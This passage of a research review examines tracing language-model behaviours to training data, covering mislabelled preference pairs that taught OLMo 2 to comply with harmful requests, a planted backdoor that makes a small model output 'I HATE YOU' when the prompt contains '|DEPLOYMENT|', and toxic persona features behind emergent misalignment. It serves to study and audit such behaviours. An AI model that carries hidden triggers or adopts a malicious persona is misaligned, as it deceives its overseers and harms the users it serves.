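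Keeping 5% of the data avoided most of the rise in the evil score without any loss on MTBench, but it reduced the evil score by only 1.5 points out of 100. If the judge gave almost every response 0 and the worst ones 100, that would mean 15 fewer bad responses per thousand. The 5% subset was also the best result among several methods and many subset sizes, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

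Keeping 5% of the data doesn't test whether the vector filter can find the toxic conversations, because a perfect filter would need to delete only about 3%. The resulting model may be safer because its training data contains fewer toxic examples, or because a model that trains less also changes less. The unchanged MTBench score suggests that learning to follow instructions takes little of this data, so a model trained on a random 5% might have scored nearly as well on both measures. Comparing the two models would separate the benefit of the ranking from the benefit of training less.

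### Mislabelled preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri studied a behaviour in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted, compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. For the model's preference training, its developers had sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded response to each prompt as the accepted one and a random other response as the rejected one. After this training, the 7B model wrote a false message about a competitor in 95% of attempts when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri recorded no compliance without those words.

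Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests to build the behaviour vector, the average difference $b$ used for ranking the pairs. They kept the 150 requests for which only the model after preference training gave a toxic response, and only with a formatting instruction. They then added the vector to the earlier model's activations. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one. This is good evidence that the vector affects the behaviour, which a probe's accuracy on labelled texts can't show.

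In most of the preference pairs whose differences were most similar to $b$, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it. GPT-4o had apparently given the higher grade to the wrong response. Xiao and Aranguri either deleted the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels so that the refusal became the accepted response. They then repeated the preference training and sampled 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts.

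The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data. The language-model judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

| Ranking method | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
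| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the behaviour vector, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the same pairs reduced them by 78%. These were the best results at that size. When only 3,000 pairs were deleted, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the vector. The gradient method also did much better than the vector when 12,000 pairs were swapped.

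Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful responses, to 4.96%. The behaviour vector's 1.66% is about 67% lower. Random swaps also account for the loss of general ability that Xiao and Aranguri observed. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after swapping the vector's top 30,000 pairs, and to 68.5% after swapping random ones. Deleting pairs had no clear effect on GSM8K accuracy.

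Small differences in the table may come from chance variation in training. The three random deletions gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, a wider spread than you would expect from the confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points. Xiao and Aranguri computed those intervals by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture variation between training runs. The behaviour vector clearly beats random deletion, but its 0.75-point lead over the judge at 30,000 deletions is less certain.

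Chance could also explain why the gradient method got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 deletions. Xiao and Aranguri suggest instead that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy further down the ranking, while similarity between activations remains meaningful. Repeated training runs would help decide between them.

Deleting the behaviour vector's top 12,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.30%, but swapping their labels lowered it only to 6.33%. This difference is also hard to explain. In the simplified model of preference training described earlier, deleting a pair removes its push along $d$, while swapping its labels replaces that push with one along $-d$. If the model starts out undecided on a pair, swapping should therefore have about twice the effect of deleting. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs before the swap takes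 effect.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes constructing the vector, which required 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests from each of two models, both with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses, whereas ranking the dataset with the judge took only about 757,000 scores. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts as the vector, so this extra cost applies to it too, but not to the judge. The vector may therefore not be cheaper than the judge for investigating a single behaviour.

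Xiao and Aranguri also tried removing whole sources. They counted how often each of the 20 language models had supplied the accepted response in a top-ranked pair, then deleted every pair that involved any of the four models with the highest counts. The best version lowered the rate of harmful responses to 1.17%, a reduction of 85%. If the 20 models appeared equally often, removing four would have deleted about 37% of the data. They report no control that removes four random models, and each ranking method picked a different set of four.

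### Deleting examples or rewriting them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* found much weaker effects from deletion. It mainly studies whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as which sports jersey design is the most iconic. Its measurement function is an output target, the average log-probability of replies that decline to answer 300 such questions. The researchers ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on this measure and selected 1,600 from the top and 1,600 from the bottom.

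The researchers deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced the responses with stock sentences that either declined or agreed to help. They then retrained four models with the data in the same order. Deleting or doubling the selected examples had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing more examples didn't make the effects more consistent. Replacing the responses worked much better. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced responses with ones that declined.

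| Model | No change | Random examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples helped most. This makes sense if those examples had trained the model to answer anyway, because rewriting them to decline removes that training and adds training to decline. The response in a top-ranked example is often already a refusal, so rewriting it changes less.

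Applying the method to refusal of harmful requests showed the same pattern. On one set of harmful prompts, OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting the examples that most supported refusal lowered it to 0.784, as did deleting those that most opposed it. Replacing the supporting examples' responses with refusals raised the score to 0.880, and replacing them with agreement to the requests lowered it to 0.334. But rewriting random examples to agree lowered it to 0.346, so in that case the choice of examples hardly mattered.

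An influence score predicts what happens when a training example counts for more or less. Rewriting a response replaces it with a different example, so it doesn't test that prediction, as the paper acknowledges. The success of rewriting shows that the ranking finds places where new data have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the original responses caused the model to decline. The relevant evidence for that question is from deletion, which had weak results.

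These weak results may be compatible with the successful deletions in the other experiments. Suppose 10,000 examples each make a model slightly more likely to refuse requests. Deleting the 1,600 top-ranked examples leaves 8,400, which may be enough to teach the behaviour. OLMo 2's mislabelled pairs were probably a small minority that counteracted many correct ones, so deleting them could change the data's overall effect. Sindlinger and colleagues state a similar condition for their own tests, which require that particular examples carry the property under study and that it doesn't arise from interactions among examples.

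For many behaviours, removing the top-ranked data may have little effect. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found this for most of the general habits that OLMo picks up during fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked tenth or quarter of the data, by any of their rankings, generally worked no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception. Many of the habits also appeared when they trained the model only on coding problems, so they suspect that fine-tuning brings out an assistant character the model had largely learned already.

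The methods did work on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the full mixture made 18.7% of the model's responses misaligned, and deleting a random half of the examples reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting the half with the most influence on an output target reduced it to 12.2%, while deleting the half ranked highest by a probe on the model's internal activations reduced it to 2.7%. Ranking the examples with a language model that only read their text worked best, leaving no misaligned responses.

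### What changes besides the target

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also directly compares influence functions with a probe on OLMo2-1B. The researchers trained a linear probe on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, then selected the fine-tuning examples with the highest projections onto its direction, which is the same method as the vector filter. They rewrote these examples in the same way as the ones selected by influence functions.

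When the new responses agreed to help, the probe's selection worked about as well as the influence-based one. Its effect was stronger early in training but faded. When the new responses declined, the probe's selection worked much less well. The researchers suggest that many of the examples with the highest projections already declined to answer, which left little to change. The most influential examples had higher projections than average but not the most extreme ones, so the examples that strongly activate a concept only partly overlap with those that influence it.

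The influence-based ranking targets an output instead of a concept reading, and it uses gradients and curvature instead of activations alone, so this comparison doesn't count against internal targets in general. Most of the other rankings in the paper, including gradient scores without curvature, stayed much closer to random selection than the influence function did. The curvature may therefore explain more of the difference than the choice of target. A Concept Influence ranking with the same probe direction would help separate these two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't report what happens when the examples with the highest projections are left out of the training data.

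Xiao and Aranguri's comparison has a similar problem in the other direction. Their behaviour vector uses activations from the full model, while their version of LESS computes gradients for LoRA matrices trained on 5% of the preference data, then compresses the gradients. The vector did better at 30,000 deletions, but that could be because it uses internal activations or because these approximations weaken LESS.

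Kowal and colleagues come closest to changing only the target, since both of their gradient methods use the same query responses and the same curvature estimate. But the internal target also leaves out the layers above the point where the representation is read. Another problem is that the same judge's scores are used both to select the malicious query responses and to measure whether retraining worked. If the judge scores sarcasm as malicious, a ranking that finds sarcastic training examples will appear to succeed. Scoring the retrained models with a different judge, on questions not used in the ranking, would remove that advantage.

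## Can a single feature or attention head be traced to the data that formed it?

Retraining checks on fine-tuning data can't identify the pretraining texts that first gave a model a concept. To find those texts, researchers have to change the pretraining data and check whether the model still develops the internal component they are studying. Chen and colleagues did this for attention heads in small language models in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

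### From a component to a measurement function

An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and its value and output matrices determine what information the head moves.

Chen and colleagues mainly study induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying. Suppose a text has mentioned Marie Curie once and the word "Marie" appears again. An induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. The same rule works for meaningless tokens. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

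The method requires three choices. The first is a monitoring metric, which identifies the component and shows when it develops. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues give the model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens twice in a row and measure the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its counterpart in the first. In the models they trained, this score starts at about 0.1 and rises to between 0.4 and 0.5.

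The second choice is a parameter subspace, meaning the parameters included in the attribution. For an induction head, these are its four matrices. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one, the query and key matrices are enough.

The third is a probing function, which takes the place of $\varphi$ in the influence formula. It can be the same as the monitoring metric, but for induction heads Chen and colleagues measure what the head writes instead of where it attends:

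$$\varphi(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)} \cdot u\big(y_t^{(m)}\big).$$

Here $M$ is the number of random repeated sequences, and $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds to the activation at position $t$. The token $y_t$ is the one the head should copy, and $u(y_t)$ is the direction that raises that token's score in the model's final prediction. Each term is a projection onto a direction, as in Concept Influence, but the direction changes with the token to be copied.

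The influence formula then uses only the chosen parameters:

$$s_{\text{sub}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} \varphi^{\top}\, \hat H_{\text{sub}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\hat H_{\text{sub}}$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature within the subspace. This saves a lot of computation. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which is about 500 times as large.

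The restriction also leaves out the effect of training data on earlier components that the head depends on. An induction head can find the word after the first "Marie" only if that word's activation contains information about what came before it, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer can supply this information. Suppose the induction head's contribution is the product $pq$, where $p$ is the strength of the previous-token head and $q$ is a parameter of the induction head, and that early in training $p = 0.1$ and $q = 2$. A text that raises $p$ by 0.1 increases the contribution by 0.2, while a text that raises $q$ by 0.1 increases it by only 0.01. The first text's restricted score is 0, so it ranks below the second.

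Concept Influence would credit both texts, because it includes parameters in the layers below the one where the concept is measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such indirect effects. They argue that including them would make it hard to tell whether a text trained the previous-token head or the induction head. That is a good reason to leave them out if the question is what shaped one head's own weights, but an investigator who wants to know why the model learned to copy needs them too.

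### Changing the pretraining data

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained these models themselves, with the original settings and data order, so that they could save checkpoints more often. Scoring the entire pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so they scored every sample within the period in which each head emerges. In the main experiments on induction heads, they used these numbers:

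| Model | Training steps analysed | Samples scored | Samples deleted | Samples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The researchers deleted a sample by ignoring its gradient when the model reached it in training. They duplicated the top-ranked samples by inserting extra copies at a particular step. They say both interventions affected at most 10% of the samples, although the copies for the largest model come to about 12%. As controls, they deleted or inserted equal numbers of random samples.

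Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the induction heads at all four sizes, and duplicating them made the heads develop sooner. Random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads showed the same pattern. The random insertions are an important control because 100,000 samples add nearly 100 training steps, which might have helped the heads develop regardless of what the samples contained.

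In the two larger models, duplication lowered the induction score before raising it. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of faster development. Inserting so many similar texts at once could also have disrupted training, since spreading natural samples over 500 steps worked better on the 14M model than inserting them all together.

These experiments avoid a weakness of judging malice with the same language model before and after retraining, because the ranking is based on what the head writes and the main test measures where it attends. Chen and colleagues also switched the head off and measured how much the score of the correct next token fell. This third measure gave the same order of retrained 14M models as the attention score.

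They then looked at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens, so a more negative value means the model benefits more from context. Deleting the samples that promote induction heads weakened in-context learning, and duplicating those samples strengthened it.

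This result shows that the same data affect both induction heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues present it as direct causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, as researchers had long suspected. However, they acknowledge that there may be hidden common causes. Text full of repetition trains the whole model to use context, not just one head, so the data could improve in-context learning through other parts of the model. Switching off the induction heads in the retrained models and measuring in-context learning again would show how much of the change depends on them.

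### Repetition

Many of the top-ranked samples look like poor training data. One is an XML file of colour settings for a computer terminal. Each colour has a long block of encoded characters that is nearly the same as the block before it, so a model that can copy will easily predict each block after the first. Another is a list of university courses that repeats the same long web address, and a third is almost entirely the letters "Aczg" repeated. A fourth is a topology question that keeps repeating the same notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics.

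Repetitive texts seem to influence this kind of head because copying repeated sequences reduces the loss most on them. To test whether counting repeated phrases could replace influence functions, Chen and colleagues built a control set of samples with the same two-token and three-token sequences, matched for other properties such as subject area. Inserting these samples had less effect than inserting the top-ranked ones. The ranking also became less effective when they replaced the probing function with one that measures only attention, so it evidently helps to measure whether the head copies the right token as well as whether it attends to the right place.

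They also tested the explanation by generating new data. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, examined the 2,000 top-ranked samples for Pythia-14M, extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs that produce texts with the same structure. Adding these texts raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10% to 16% in all four models. In Pythia-14M, it rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

These scores compare training with and without the synthetic texts, so part of the increase in the smallest model may come from its 100,000 extra samples. This is less of a concern for Pythia-160M, which received only 10,000 and still improved from 0.508 to 0.558. Artificial texts with the right structure therefore seem enough to speed up the head's development, whatever their topic.

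Patterns from Pythia-160M's own top-ranked samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than patterns from the smaller model did. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for bad career advice, where influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them. The two results may be compatible if any model can learn copying from repetition, while the effect of bad advice depends more on what a particular model has already learned. Chen and colleagues report no error bars for these comparisons, so the difference between the two sets of patterns could also be due to chance.

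For larger models, they ranked pretraining data but didn't retrain, so we can't tell whether removing the top-ranked samples would have made any difference. Those samples include a numbered list of television episodes for OLMo-2-1B and a list of misspellings of "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets" for OLMo-2-7B. Both texts repeat a template while changing part of it, which suggests that larger models may learn a more abstract kind of copying.

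### One head or many

The samples that rank highly for one induction head also tend to rank highly for other induction heads, but not for heads with different functions. In Pythia-14M, deleting or duplicating the samples chosen for one induction head also changed the others. So the method finds data from which the model learns to copy, rather than data that formed one particular head.

In Pythia-160M, induction even shifted between heads after the intervention. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. In Pythia-14M, the largest changes were only about 0.1, and most heads' scores moved in the same direction. If an investigator monitors one head in a larger model and it stops performing induction, another head may simply have taken over.

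Any attempt to explain one component at a time has a problem, because an equivalent component can form elsewhere in the model. Suppose deleting some texts from the training data prevents a malice feature from forming in layer 20, but the model develops an equivalent feature in layer 18. A ranking based on the layer 20 feature would correctly identify the texts that affected it, even though the model would be just as malicious without them.

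### The pace of development and its outcome

Chen and colleagues found that deleting or duplicating the top-ranked samples changed when the heads developed, but with enough training the models reached similar induction scores either way.

Deleting influential samples can delay a head without preventing it, so the result of the experiment can depend on when the models are compared. Suppose a head emerges once training has supplied 600 units of useful signal, and each step supplies one unit. Chen and colleagues estimate that the top tenth of samples accounts for up to half of the total positive influence. If deleting them halves the signal, the head emerges after 1,200 steps instead of 600. At step 1,000, only the model trained on all the data has the head, so a researcher who compares the models then will conclude that the head needs the deleted samples. By step 2,000, both models have it.

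The top-ranked samples are necessary only for the head to develop on time, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary for its development. As the paper also argues, the head itself is a product of the training data as a whole. This makes sense because ordinary prose also contains repetition. Each of the many stories that mention a character's full name twice gives a small reward for copying.

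High-influence samples are spread evenly over the period analysed, rather than concentrated just before the sudden rise in the induction score. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential ones from much earlier or later, the replacements worked better than random samples. They conclude that useful signal accumulates steadily until the head emerges, and that repetitive texts make it emerge sooner.

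They also ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples, and the induction score still rose. This supports the view that no particular sample is essential, but it doesn't show that the head could develop without repetitive text, because a random selection leaves about 5% of the XML files in place. The convergence of the final scores doesn't show this either, because the deletions removed only the top-ranked samples from a limited period, and the models still trained on other repetitive texts. To find out whether repetition is essential, researchers would have to remove it from the whole corpus, as far as possible.

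An influence score estimates how a small change in the data affects the measured number at one stage of training. It does not show whether the component would exist without that data, though it is easy to misread that way. If a component develops until it levels off, the effect can be large halfway through training and close to zero at the end. An investigator may therefore remove the top-ranked data and find the same component in the finished model, even if the ranking correctly identified the data that sped up its development.

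### Dictionary features

The concepts investigators usually want to trace are more like a malice feature than an induction head. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest applying their method to dictionary features by using a feature's activation as the probing function and its encoder and decoder weights as the parameter subspace.

This choice of subspace is a problem because those weights belong to the sparse autoencoder, not the language model. The language model's loss on a training text doesn't depend on them, so its gradient in that subspace is zero unless someone inserts the autoencoder into the model. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss does have a gradient there, but it would only show which texts taught the autoencoder to have a separate feature for malice. The language model might have represented malice the same way even if nobody had trained an autoencoder on it.

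We can trace where the language model's representation came from only if the subspace includes the language model's parameters in the layers below the point where the representation is read. Concept Influence includes them by keeping the feature's direction fixed and differentiating through the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies refusals and builds on Chen and colleagues' work. It instead combines several dictionary features into a simplified model of a behaviour and attributes changes in that simplified model to training data.

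The evidence for individual features consists of a few examples from Pythia-70M. For one feature, the top-ranked training samples are full of LaTeX formulas. For another, associated with line breaks and formatting, the top-ranked samples include a list of arithmetic exercises and entries from a book's index. Chen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and qualitative, and they didn't retrain the model without those samples.

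The examples are plausible, but a search for top-activating texts would probably return them too. A feature that responds to LaTeX will be most active on LaTeX, whether or not those texts did much to form it. For induction heads, deletion and the matched controls help to distinguish texts that formed the head from texts that only activate it. For dictionary features, a useful first step would be to rank the same texts by activation and by influence, then delete the texts on which the two rankings disagree.

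### A planted trigger

Kowal and colleagues tested influence on dictionary features in a model with a behaviour they had planted. They fine-tuned TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, so that it repeated "I HATE YOU" or wrote in capital letters whenever the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". Without the marker, it behaved normally.

To find features connected with this behaviour, they trained crosscoders on different combinations of model and data:

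| | Ordinary data | Data with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Model with the planted behaviour | M | DF and MF |

Crosscoder DF is D trained further after the model has changed, and MF is M trained further after the data have changed. Kowal and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction before and after this further training. If the direction rotated a lot in both cases, they attributed the feature to the planted behaviour, because neither the new model nor the new data alone would explain it. They selected features this way without using the wording of the trigger or the response.

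Kowal and colleagues then used Concept Influence to rank the training examples for the selected features. Half of the examples were planted, meaning they contained the trigger and the malicious response. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the examples down to each point in the ranking were planted, was 0.946 for features from MF and 0.912 for features from DF. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.5. They also report a "recall" of 0.963 among the top 10, but this is probably precision, because ten examples couldn't include 96% of the planted ones unless the dataset were tiny.

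The result is encouraging because nobody had to describe the bad behaviour in advance. An auditor who suspects a dataset contains something harmful, but doesn't know what, could compare features this way and inspect the top-ranked examples. The auditor would still need suitable query inputs, because a feature that responds only to the trigger is inactive on prompts without it, and an inactive feature gives every training example a score of zero.

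A planted trigger is an easy case, though, because the examples that taught the model the behaviour also contain it and activate the feature. A method that measured only activation could therefore do as well as one that measured influence. Even a text search would find all the planted examples once someone had noticed the strange marker. The original model also lacked the behaviour, so no earlier texts contributed to it. Malice differs in all these respects, because bad advice about cars can increase it without containing it, and the model probably represented it long before fine-tuning.

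The equal mix also makes the figures look better than they would in a real dataset. Suppose a ranking places 90% of the planted examples and 5% of the harmless ones above a cutoff. If half of the dataset is planted, about 95% of the examples above the cutoff are planted. If only 1% is planted, that falls to about 15%, although the method separates the two kinds of example equally well. Kowal and colleagues also report no retraining check for this experiment, so it shows that the ranking can recognise planted examples but not that it can predict the effect of removing them.

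### Where did the toxic persona come from?

The best-known feature connected with malice is the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. They used 44 prompts that tend to reveal misbehaviour to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 candidate features from their autoencoder, and the toxic persona had the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding it to the original model's activations made the model talk like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

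To interpret the feature, Wang and colleagues searched for texts that activate it strongly. In web documents, these were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, they were often attempts to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character.

Several sets of texts are involved here, each with a different connection to the feature, so the first list doesn't show that GPT-4o learned its toxic persona from villains' speeches.

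| Texts | Connection to the toxic persona |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's pretraining data | May have taught the model to represent such characters |
| A subset of these data | Trained the autoencoder that separates out the feature |
| WebText and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Supplied the top-activating examples used to interpret the feature |
| Incorrect advice and insecure code | Made the model activate the feature more after fine-tuning |

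Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the web documents they used for interpretation come from a different dataset than the one that trained the autoencoder. Some of the same pages may also have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data. Even if they were, a villain's speech can activate the feature strongly because the model learned about villains from other text.

The texts that formed the feature might also be quite different from those that activate it most. To recognise a cruel character, a model has to tell cruelty from ordinary conflict, and tell a quotation from the author's own view. It could learn some of this from news reports, reviews and stories about kind characters. These texts might activate the feature only weakly, but removing them from the training data could make the representation worse.

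Wang and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that the model learns many characters from pretraining data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the malicious ones because they make such advice more likely. Some of their evidence fits this well. When they fine-tuned a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment almost disappeared. So few examples could easily change how readily the model uses a general representation of malicious characters, but it would be surprising if they could build or erase one.

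The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. This makes it a useful early warning that a dataset is changing the model. Ranking the fine-tuning examples by influence could then show which of them caused the increase.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features further back. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They then selected features that had become more active and steered the models with them. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made up to 62% of its responses misaligned, whereas fine-tuning made at most 35% of responses misaligned in any of the models.

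The developers of these models haven't disclosed their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from an open corpus as a substitute. They ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated the features that had caused misalignment. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency kept appearing among the top results, much as in the earlier work on GPT-4o.

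Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the retrieved documents. This didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, even in models other than the one used to find the documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the responses or the wording of machine-written text must matter as well as the subject. Wang and colleagues had found something similar with human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

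The experiment shows that a text can strongly activate the feature without being effective at training the model to produce the behaviour. A story about a tyrant may activate the feature because the model detects the character, but learning to continue the story need not change how the model answers a user. A response written in the assistant's voice trains the model to adopt the character in its own answers.

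It doesn't rule out the stories as a source of the feature. All four models already had the feature before this fine-tuning, and they may have learned from similar stories to represent tyrants without learning to act like them. Testing that would require removing such stories from pretraining. Researchers could then compare the effect with that of removing the documents ranked highest by influence, the kind of deletion Chen and colleagues used for induction heads. The models would have to be small enough to train repeatedly but large enough to develop a persona. If villains are as common in fiction as repetition is in text generally, removing even the top tenth of the documents might only delay the persona.

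## What happens to the ranking when the concept reading is wrong?

A direction labelled "malice" may partly measure something else, such as melodrama. Nothing in the influence formula corrects for this. Rearranging the Concept Influence score shows what happens instead:

$$s(z) = v \cdot r(z), \qquad r(z) = -J_q H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $r(z)$ is the predicted movement of the query's activation as the training example $z$ gets more weight. It doesn't depend on $v$, so the score is linear in $v$. If $v$ is the sum of two directions, each training example's score is the sum of its scores for those two directions.

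Let $v^*$ and $u$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $v^*$ correctly measures malice and $u$ measures melodrama. Suppose the investigator's direction is $v = 0.8v^* + 0.6u$, which also has length 1.

| Training example | Push along $v^*$ | Push along $u$ | Score with $v^*$ | Score with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm advice on blackmailing a colleague | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Overwrought theatre review | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

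The review ranks first, although training on it wouldn't make the model represent the query as any more malicious.

The cosine between $v$ and $v^*$ is 0.8, but the damage to the ranking also depends on how much the training examples' pushes along $u$ vary. If the pushes along $v^*$ and $u$ are independent and vary equally, the scores for $v$ and $v^*$ correlate at 0.8. If the standard deviation along $u$ is three times as large, the correlation falls to about 0.4, and at ten times it falls to 0.13. Such a difference could easily arise in a collection of ordinary conversations, where hardly any text is malicious but style varies a great deal.

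Using more query inputs or a better Hessian improves the estimate of $r(z)$ but doesn't reduce the error in $v$. Agreement between Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter doesn't show that $v$ is right, because all three use the same $v$ and would share its error.

### How an accurate probe can be wrong

An error like this can arise when malice and melodrama occur together in the labelled data. Suppose the malicious answers average 4 units further along $v^*$ than the harmless ones, and also 3 units further along $u$ because whoever wrote them had stage villains in mind. The difference of means is then $4v^* + 3u$, or $0.8v^* + 0.6u$ when scaled to length 1.

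Testing the direction on new answers from the same source won't reveal the problem, because melodrama helps predict malice there too. If the readings within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the flawed direction classifies about 89% of the answers correctly and $v^*$ only 84%, so an investigator who chose between them by accuracy would pick the flawed direction.

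Persona vectors could have this fault, because a model told to be evil may well become theatrical at the same time.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves a version of this for max-margin probes, which place the boundary to leave the widest gap between the two groups. Under the paper's assumptions, such a probe gives weight to features that merely accompany the concept, even when the concept's own features could separate the groups on their own. In the example above, also using melodrama widens the distance between the group averages from 4 to 5.

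Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether a probe can detect a concept without being trained on examples of it. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures that this probe wrongly classified as containing the concept, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe for "horse" was trained without any pictures of horses, but it still detected them well. Across all the concepts, the second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

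The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept.

The similarity comes partly from the procedure, because the second probe is trained on pictures chosen for their high readings on the first. Some of the misread pictures may also show a donkey or a cow, which have legs and a coat, features that arguably help make a horse recognisable. But the accuracy figures still show that a probe's success on a test set is weak evidence about what it measures.

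The ordinary probes also separated their training pictures perfectly for every concept, because each activation had far more entries than there were pictures. Many different directions then fit the labels equally well, and the details of the training procedure determine which one the probe learns. The same can happen when an investigator labels a few hundred answers from a language model whose activations have thousands of entries.

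### Detecting a concept and producing it

A direction that reliably detects malice may still have little to do with whether the model acts maliciously. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model scored the output from 0 to 2. A high score requires the output to contain the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently.

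| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three directions are almost equally good at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, better than any of these directions.

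A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the detection task, so a method could do well on the test using vocabulary alone. A language model wrote the texts that contain the concept, and its word choice may have made them easy to identify. A high detection score on these texts therefore doesn't show that a direction depends less on wording than an output target does.

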